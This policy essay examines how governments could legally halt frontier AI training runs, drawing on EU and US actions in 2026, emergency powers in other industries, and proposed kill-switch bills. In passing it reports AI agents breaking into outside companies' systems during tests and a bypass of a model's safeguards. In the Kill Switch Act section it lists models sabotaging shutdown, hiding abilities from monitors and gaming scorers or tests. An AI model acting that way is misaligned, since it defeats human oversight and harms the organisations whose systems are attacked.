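According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. By then, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Asked about OpenAI's agents in September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this threat as new in connection with actual incidents.

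In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent both companies requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient. It adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents at all. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found similar doubts among lawyers in September, after Google reported that one of its models had got into three real companies' systems during a test.

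By late November the Commission was still collecting information. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go further, with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

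Staffing may explain some of the caution. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Four months is also a short time for a new regulator, and the Act itself suggests asking questions first. But training runs would often finish before a supervisor moving at this pace could stop them.

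### The American order of June 2026

The United States had no comparable statute and acted much faster. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to set up voluntary testing of frontier models. According to S&P Global (2026), a developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. The White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Developers can refuse to take part, and those that participate can keep training while officials examine the model, because the testing concerns release.

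A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. Someone close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release. Then another company, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around the safeguards.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

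The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

On 26 June a second letter allowed selected organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said that Fable would return worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, in exchange, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and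 future models. The department said it could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The government had therefore used an export licence to bargain for commitments about future models.

### Could export law stop a training run?

The department based the letter on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can apply such controls through an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation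 that a new regulation normally needs.

The weakness of the June letter was that using a model is probably not an export. A customer abroad receives only answers, while the weights stay on the company's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law didn't cover it.

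The government might reply that access to a model does give away some of the technology, because foreign competitors can train an imitation on the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained, because export regulators have said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

Export law fits a model's weights much better than its answers. Rozenshtein calls the weights the actual technology, and the Harvard essay agrees that giving a foreign employee access to them probably counts as an export. The June letter therefore had its strongest legal basis in its effect on Anthropic's foreign staff, which is also the part most relevant to training.

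If the department sent a similar letter about a half-trained model, American employees could continue the run in an American data centre, since nothing would leave the country or pass to a foreigner. But foreign researchers would have to stop working with the weights, and the company couldn't move a checkpoint to a data centre abroad. At a laboratory that depends on foreign researchers, this might slow the run badly or even stop it. The letter would still be a poor substitute for a halt order, because it would exclude people by citizenship while the dangerous computation continued. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

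No court has decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

### Emergency and defence-production law

The president has other powers that nobody wrote with AI in mind. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block many transactions involving foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The government has already used it to stop some cloud-computing services to Russia. According to the Harvard essay, the act would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export law, partly because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials",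 which might include a model's answers. The act is an even worse fit for a domestic training run. A lawyer might argue that it applies to a developer with foreign investors, since it covers property in which foreigners have an interest, but using it to stop an American company's work on American soil on that basis would be a very aggressive reading.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require domestic companies to put defence orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory, the president could use an allocation order to take away the chips a training run needs. But Congress wrote the law mainly to ensure production, and a developer would argue that it doesn't authorise the government to stop production because the product is dangerous.

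The Defense Production Act has a better record as a way to gather information. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used it to require developers to report planned and current training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests. The order applied during training, as a halt power would have to, but it gave officials no authority to stop a run. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

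### Asking without ordering

Governments can also ask companies to hold back their models. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't optimal. Officials had also asked Anthropic to hold back its models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, and sent the export letter after the company did not. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

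In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping anyone develop new attacks.

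The agency asked the companies to pause a line of research, not a training run, and they adopted their own precautions instead. This may have been a sensible compromise. But a supervisor that wanted to stop a run in its ninth week would also depend on the developer agreeing that the danger was serious enough.

### Political use of improvised powers

Many people suspected that the June order was political. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The two were still in court when the order came. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation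 that officials were singling out Anthropic.

None of this proves a vindictive motive. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but also that other departments hadn't reviewed it and the law didn't require them to. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Without a published standard or the evidence, an outsider can't tell a justified emergency order from a punishment.

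An order to stop training would raise the same suspicion, and perhaps more, because the public can't see an unreleased model and a halt gives the developer's competitors time to catch up. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever somebody finds a vulnerability, which every model has. One could conclude that officials should not have this power.

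But governments have already shown that they will act without a statute written for this purpose. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Despite its experience, Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe deployments, if a statute makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts. A statute could specify what officials must find before they act, what evidence the developer gets to see and how quickly a judge must hear an appeal. The AI Act does some of this for fines. The Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. A halt order couldn't wait 21 days, so the developer would mostly have to respond after the run had stopped.

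A defined power would be easier to review, but officials could still misuse it for political reasons. An official with a grudge can apply a clear rule to one company and overlook its competitor, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Congress would also have to limit the older powers, or an administration that couldn't meet the new standard could send an is-informed letter instead.

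Speed also matters for judicial review. Legion sued 11 days after the June order, and the government withdrew the order a week later, before any judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

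## How do other regulators stop dangerous work at once?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic left questions open, most of which legislators and courts settled decades ago in older industries. A federal mine inspector in the United States can order miners out of part of a mine on the spot, and the owner can't get the order suspended while contesting it. Nuclear, banking and aviation regulators have comparable powers. Workplace safety inspectors, who see many of the same dangers as mine inspectors, usually have to go to court first.

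| Regulator | Trigger | Who decides | Does a challenge suspend the order? | Test on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | Danger that could kill or seriously injure someone before anyone can fix it | The inspector on site | No | Did the inspector reasonably judge the danger imminent? |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Public health, safety or interest requires speed, or the violation was wilful | The commission, or senior staff acting for it | No | Is there adequate evidence? |
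| Bank supervisors (temporary order) | Conduct likely to ruin or weaken the bank, or unusable records | Senior officials | Only if a court suspends it | The statute sets no test for the temporary order; the final one needs a preponderance of the evidence |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Emergency affecting air safety | The administrator | Only if a court suspends it | Does substantial evidence support the findings? |
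| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Danger of death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it | A federal judge, at the labor secretary's request | Only if a court suspends it | The judge weighs the evidence before work stops |

### An inspector who can empty a mine

Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, without warning. If an inspector sees a roof starting to give way, under section 107(a) of the Mine Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, the inspector decides whether the danger is imminent and, if so, how much of the mine it affects. The inspector then signs a written order describing the danger and the area. The operator must get everyone out of that area except the people needed to fix the problem and a few others, such as officials. Nobody else may go back until an inspector finds that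 both the danger and its cause are gone.

A mine inspector can stop dangerous work without a judge's permission or evidence that the operator broke a rule. A roof can fall even when the operator has followed every regulation. An agency supervising AI would need the same power, since a training run can also become dangerous when the developer has broken no rules.

The operator has 30 days to ask the independent Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) to cancel the order. The commission must move quickly, but neither it nor the courts may suspend the order in the meantime. The miners' representative can also ask for a review, including when the miners think an inspector lifted an order too soon. AI has no obvious equivalent of the miners' representative. If a supervisor let a run resume too early, the developer would have no reason to complain and the public might not know.

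Operators sometimes get these orders overturned. In a case against Utah Power & Light, FMSHRC (1991) cancelled an order that an inspector had issued over poor visibility. It required an impending threat that justified immediate withdrawal, not just a serious hazard that might hurt someone at some future time. Many orders to halt AI training would fail that test, because the worry about a half-trained model is often what it will be able to do several weeks later.

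A less familiar part of the same statute, section 107(b), is closer to the AI problem. It applies when conditions are not yet an imminent danger, but existing technology can't correct them and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining won't make them one. People who want to pause frontier training describe their fears in almost the same terms. This procedure is much slower than the one for imminent danger, where a single inspector can order miners out. Under section 107(b), the inspector can only give notice, and the Labor Department must investigate and offer a public hearing before it can order anyone out.

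### An order that takes effect before the hearing

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective immediately, if it gives reasons, when public health, safety or interest requires it or when the violation was wilful. Otherwise, the recipient can usually contest the order before it takes effect. Each order sets out the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts behind it, and the recipient has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing.

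The recipient can then challenge the order's immediate effect separately from the order itself, but must produce evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or a mistake. The agency's staff have five days to reply, and NRC (2015) confirmed that they bear the final burden of persuading the presiding officer. They need "adequate evidence", which is roughly what police need for an arrest. The officer can't suspend the order while considering the challenge, and even a decision in the recipient's favour has no effect until the commission has reviewed it.

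The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down immediately without waiting for a reactor to malfunction. It did so in March 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

The NRC can also bar individuals from licensed nuclear work immediately, as its staff did in 2020 to Joseph Shea, an executive at the Tennessee Valley Authority. According to NRC records, the staff cited the seriousness of the issues, the "deliberate nature of the actions" and Shea's wide influence in the organisation. Shea asked for a hearing and argued that the staff had too little evidence of deliberate misconduct. An agency supervising AI might want a similar power over a manager who hid a test result, since removing the manager could sometimes be enough to let the training run continue safely.

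### Supervisors who work inside the bank

Banking comes closest to continuous supervision. Examiners work on site all year at the largest American banks, reading internal reports and questioning staff. Anthropic cited this model when it gave METR staff access to the company.

Examiners see problems early, but the usual process for forcing a bank to correct them is slow. Under the U.S. Code's *Cease-and-desist proceedings*, the agency serves a notice of charges and normally holds a hearing 30 to 60 days later. Any cease-and-desist order it then issues takes effect 30 days after the bank receives it. A bank that contests the charges has at least two months before it must comply, and usually longer, because an administrative law judge must write a recommendation and the agency's leaders must then decide. If the bank consents, the order can take effect the day it is issued.

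The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual *Cease-and-Desist Actions* (2022) describes temporary emergency orders that bind a bank as soon as it receives them. The FDIC can issue one if the bank would probably become insolvent, lose substantial assets or harm its depositors before an ordinary cease-and-desist case ended. The agency must also file the ordinary charges, so the bank eventually gets a full hearing. The bank has 10 days to ask a federal court to set the temporary order aside.

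The agency can also issue a temporary order if a bank's records are too incomplete to determine its financial condition. A similar power would be valuable for AI. If a developer had not kept the logs or test results needed to judge a model, the supervisor could stop the run without first proving that the model was dangerous. Developers would then have a good reason to keep records, which partly addresses the worry that penalties for recklessness encourage companies not to look for risks.

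Even supervisors with these powers and staff on site can fail to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found in *Bank Supervision* (2024) that federal supervisors identified numerous problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank from 2018 onwards but issued no enforcement actions. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and started work on an enforcement action that August, but had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023 (GAO, 2023). Customers had tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. GAO cites an estimate that the two failures cost the deposit insurance fund $22.5 billion.

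GAO blamed part of the delay on unclear procedures for moving from a warning to an order. Examiners who spend years in one bank may also become too close to its managers. After the financial crisis, a team of international regulators advised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to move its examiners out of the biggest ones (American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*). The OCC kept examiners in the banks, but American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks* reported that it would use fewer of them and move them every five years. GAO has since suggested that rotation could also protect the independence of the FDIC's case managers for large banks.

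In August 2026 the OCC moved towards more patience, announcing that it would generally give banks a chance to fix problems before taking enforcement action (OCC, 2026). Its new manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), recognises that this may be inappropriate if a bank might fail. The manual also defines an unsafe or unsound practice as one that departs from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm or a material risk to the insurance fund. Banks have had centuries to develop such standards, but frontier developers have hardly begun, so a statute that borrowed the phrase would give an AI supervisor very little to enforce.

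### Inspectors who must ask a judge

An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory can warn the employer and the workers, and can recommend that the labor secretary go to court. Only a federal judge can then order work to stop. In an emergency the judge can act without hearing from the employer, but that order lasts at most five days. If the secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, the workers can sue to make the secretary seek an order.

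Many employers presumably fix an obvious danger when an inspector points it out, so inspectors' lack of power to stop work without a court order may matter less than it seems. Some places don't require a court order. California's inspectors can forbid the use of a dangerous machine or area. British inspectors can issue a prohibition notice, which stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it.

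Going to court has the advantage that somebody outside the agency reviews the evidence before the work stops. This may take only hours when an inspector has photographs of a trench about to collapse. It could take much longer with an AI model, because each side would bring experts who disagreed about what a test meant, and a careful judge would want time to understand them. A halt power that required a judge's prior approval would therefore be slowest when the science was least settled.

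### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA already had the power to ground every MAX in the United States by an immediate order. Instead, it told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. That December, the agency estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem.

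On 10 March 2019 a second Boeing 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people aboard. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA kept reaffirming that the aircraft was safe, Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported, before grounding it on 13 March. By then the EU's regulator and at least 42 other countries had acted, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*, and Boeing recommended a worldwide suspension.

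The FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, signed the order that afternoon. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cited new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data, suggesting that the two crashes might have a shared cause. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The order also allowed special permits to fly aircraft without passengers for storage, testing and repairs. An order to halt training would need a similar exception, so that engineers could still run safety tests on a checkpoint.

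The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after what it described as a 20-month review. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) still required airlines to correct existing aircraft and train pilots before using the planes again.

In 2019 the FAA waited for evidence that two similar Boeing 737 MAX crashes had a common cause, while regulators elsewhere thought the similarity was reason enough to ground the aircraft until they knew more. The FAA had acted faster in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after battery fires that killed nobody. But only about 50 of those aircraft were in service worldwide, so grounding them was relatively cheap. The 737 MAX fleet was much larger, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An AI supervisor would face similar pressures if it depended on a developer's test results and a halt would leave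 billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

### Why the hearing can come afterwards

The US Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process, which ordinarily means some kind of hearing beforehand. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), coal companies tested the exception for emergencies by challenging a law on surface mining. That law, separate from the Mine Act, required federal officials to immediately stop any work that broke the rules and either created an immediate danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm.

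A lower court blocked orders to stop work at once because it thought the criteria for issuing them were too subjective. Inspectors had issued three such orders against one company, which suffered significant losses before getting them overturned on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with the lower court, reasoning that mistakes happen under any regulatory programme and that the three reversals showed that the appeals worked.

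The Court held that protecting public health and safety can justify acting first when speed is necessary. Congress had in mind the Buffalo Creek disaster of 1972, when a dam holding coal waste collapsed in West Virginia, killing 124 people by the Court's count and leaving 4,000 homeless. The justices also found the criteria specific enough. Under one criterion, a danger was imminent if a rational person would not expose themselves to it during the time needed to fix it.

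Under the surface-mining law, companies could get a prompt hearing after an order to stop work, and then go to court. While they waited, they could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. The lower court had wanted an answer within 24 hours, but the justices saw no reason to replace Congress's deadline with a judge's. An order also expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. The Mine Act is stricter because it rules out temporary relief.

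The Court qualified its decision in two ways that matter for AI. It said a pattern of abuse might have led to a different result, and it relied on an older rule that a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned".

### What an AI developer could argue

A developer would probably accept that officials can stop a real emergency but deny that its run was one. The rational-person test makes sense for somebody standing below an unstable dam, but it is hard to apply to a file of weights. A vaguer statute would strengthen this argument. A developer could also allege a pattern of abuse if officials halted its run and ignored a competitor with similar test results. The June order might support that claim, although a single order is a weaker record than the three in *Hodel*.

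A developer might do better to object to the delay. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a procedure that could leave a suspended banker waiting 90 days for a decision, but a frontier developer's whole training run could last 90 days. The government would reply that the checkpoint preserves the work, so most of the loss is money and time. It would probably say the same if the developer demanded compensation for a taking of its property. In *Hodel*, the Court rejected such a claim against the surface-mining law as a whole because the law did not, on its face, deny owners all economically viable use of their land. A company under a temporary halt would likewise still have its chips and could use them for other work.

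A more ambitious argument against halt orders is based on free speech. If training a model counts as speech, a halt order looks like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. The rule about property rights would then not be enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof.

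A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less well to a model's weights, which people can't read, and a halt order stops a computation before there is anything to publish. Courts have not settled whether even a finished model's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

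The outcome would probably depend on why the government stopped the run. If the model could break into computer networks, the government could argue that it was regulating a dangerous ability and that any effect on speech was incidental. The developer would have a much better case if the government acted because the model was too persuasive about politics. Legislators could reduce the risk by tying the power to specific abilities and guaranteeing a court hearing within days, with the order in force until then.

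### What a mine inspector can see

For the mining, nuclear, banking and aviation powers, legislators decided before the emergency what would trigger an order and which official would be responsible. In each case, the regulator has regular access to the industry, and the order applies at once to a defined place or activity. The owner can challenge the order afterwards, and there is a known way to get it lifted. The June letter to Anthropic was as fast as any of these orders but was not based on a published standard.

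Even a statute with all of these features could leave a supervisor unsure when to use the power. A mine inspector and the mine's operator can both see cracks in the roof, but a dangerous model's weights and the chips training it look like any other model's. Tests can reveal what the model can do, but people disagree about which results justify stopping, as the government and Anthropic did in June.

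Regulators have acted on dangers that nobody could see. In March 1979 the NRC ordered five normally running reactors to shut down because engineers had found an error in a computer program used to calculate whether the pipes would survive an earthquake. Engineers for both the NRC and the plants' owners knew how to do the calculation correctly and how much stress a pipe could take, so the owners could redo it and show which pipes needed stronger supports. Nobody yet has a comparable way to calculate, from an AI model's score on a hacking test, how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

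## Would the shutdown and licensing bills reach a training run?

Someone needs legal authority to order a halt, whatever test result would justify it. American and British legislators proposed several kinds of shutdown power in 2025 and 2026. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause development by statute. Of the other proposals, only the FRONTIER Act expressly lets an official suspend a model's development. The rest deal with a model's use or release, or with data centres, and would stop a training run only in special circumstances or if read broadly.

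None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and its unfinished bills lapse with it, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte, dates from the same month and reuses much of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In the Senate, Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act dates from September 2025, and Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) dates from March. In Britain, members of both Houses of Parliament proposed adding a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. The table also includes SB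 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Proposal | What triggers action | What it can stop | Who decides | What follows disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened, outside testing | Use of a model; possibly some training | Homeland security secretary | Up to $20 million a day |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer's own safety protocol | Training and use | The developer; a court, if the state sues | Civil penalties and court orders |
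| British amendment | An AI system has compromised an important network, with a risk of catastrophe | A data centre or a widely used AI system | Secretary of State | Officials may switch systems off; prison for failing to prepare |
| Data center moratorium | The bill becoming law | Construction and upgrades | Congress, by passing a later law | No specific penalty |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Refusing to take part in testing | Release | Congress, in the bill itself; the Energy Department runs the tests | At least $1 million a day |
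| Great American AI Act draft | Missing or false disclosures, or no audit | Nothing directly | A court, if an attorney general sues | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | Development, internal use or release | Commerce secretary | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |

### An off switch for models already on sale

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would apply to companies that offer a powerful AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

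The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from the people or software monitoring it.
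- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour in a controlled environment.

Suppose a company with a successful product is training its successor. During pretraining, the secretary would have almost no grounds for an order, because the network is only processing existing material. A test might show that a checkpoint could help design a pathogen, but that wouldn't be a covered incident, because the list of incidents doesn't include having a dangerous ability and the discovery happened in a test.

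Reinforcement learning is a harder case because it is training, which isn't obviously the same as structured testing. Models often pursue unintended goals during it, for example by tricking the software that scores them, and a determined secretary could call this behavior a covered incident. The order must be "proportionate" and "may include" the listed actions, so the secretary could argue that halting the run is proportionate even though the list doesn't mention training.

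The company would reply that every listed action concerns a working system, and that an unreleased successor isn't the product that brought the company under the law. It would probably win that argument about a new model, but the secretary would have the better case if the company were still training a model it already sells. The law wouldn't cover a developer that sells nothing, however dangerous its training run.

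The sponsors describe a broader power than the bill contains. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says the secretary could slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". It also says the bill addresses the problems behind the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and the June export order against Anthropic.

OpenAI could have claimed the exemption because the break-in began in a test, but the government would have answered that agents attacking another company are no longer in a controlled environment. The list of incidents doesn't include a way around a model's safeguards, so in Anthropic's case the government would probably have needed export law again.

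Supporters make a stronger argument for the basic duty to have an off switch. No American law requires the largest developers to be able to shut down their own models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that companies with reliable controls will release products sooner and win more customers. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, also backs the bill, but its American director, Connor Leahy, says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction.

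One could object that the trigger is too broad as well as too late. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. The requirement that action be proportionate would be the main protection against an official who wanted to use such a minor incident as grounds to intervene.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but its petition would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company would therefore have a decision within about a week, though only from the official who had issued the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

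Meanwhile, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and the department would check that it had complied. Keeping the weights helps investigators, but the bill does not expressly prohibit training them further, so the secretary would have to prohibit that in the order.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order, after notice and a hearing. Fines at the higher rate would take 400 days to reach the $8 billion at stake in the last week of the earlier example. The bill contains no prison term, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, even before a violation. Executives would take the risk of contempt for violating one more seriously than the fine.

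### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California's legislature had already passed a bill with a shutdown duty that clearly covered training. Before training a covered model, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 required a developer to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training and any copies of the model under the developer's control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters needed a similar ability to cut off a customer's training.

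SB 1047 required the developer to write a safety protocol describing when it would carry out a shutdown. The state's attorney general could sue over violations and ask a court for an injunction, but no official could order a shutdown directly. The bill therefore made sure that somebody could stop a run, but normally left that decision to the developer, which had the most to lose from stopping. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to an official, mostly for models already in use.

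Limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control addressed critics' worries about open models, but it meant the duty did not cover downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security.

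Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous, but that is a weak argument against requiring an off switch for large training runs, which are so expensive that the switch would add very little to their cost. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the idea of published safety frameworks but dropped the shutdown requirement.

### Closing a data centre, or not building it

Closing a data centre stops every training run inside it, so officials don't have to argue about whether the law covers training. The Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI to propose such a power for Britain, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel said the power would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives,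 sponsored the proposal, according to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*.

The trigger is much narrower than that description suggests. In the version in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Secretary of State must reasonably believe that an important network is already compromised, that an AI system contributed, and that there is a risk of catastrophe. The AI system must also be available to many people in Britain or to essential services. An unreleased model could not meet that condition, even if it had broken into a hospital's computers.

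The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the crossbencher Baroness Kidron proposed a wider version in the House of Lords. Their amendment, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), covers an AI system "operating from data centres", which could include a model in training. But the network must still be compromised first. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Sobel wanted a power to act on evidence "that things will go wrong", and Clement-Jones spoke of halting a runaway system before it could compromise infrastructure. Neither version would allow action that early. Adding "or is likely to be" after "is" would bring the clause much closer to what its sponsors want.

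Even if Parliament passed the clause, ministers would have no new power until they made regulations. Those regulations would require data centres to install whatever they needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The American bills require less practical preparation than this.

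Failing to prepare could bring up to two years in prison. The clause does not make it a separate offence to ignore the shutdown direction itself, although officials could get powers to close premises and turn off systems. Operators could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation, which neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act offers. Compensation would matter because a data centre may also serve customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous model.

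ITPro reports criticism that a kill switch solves only half the problem as long as British firms depend on foreign technology. The limitation is worse for training because most frontier runs take place abroad, in data centres that a British minister can't close.

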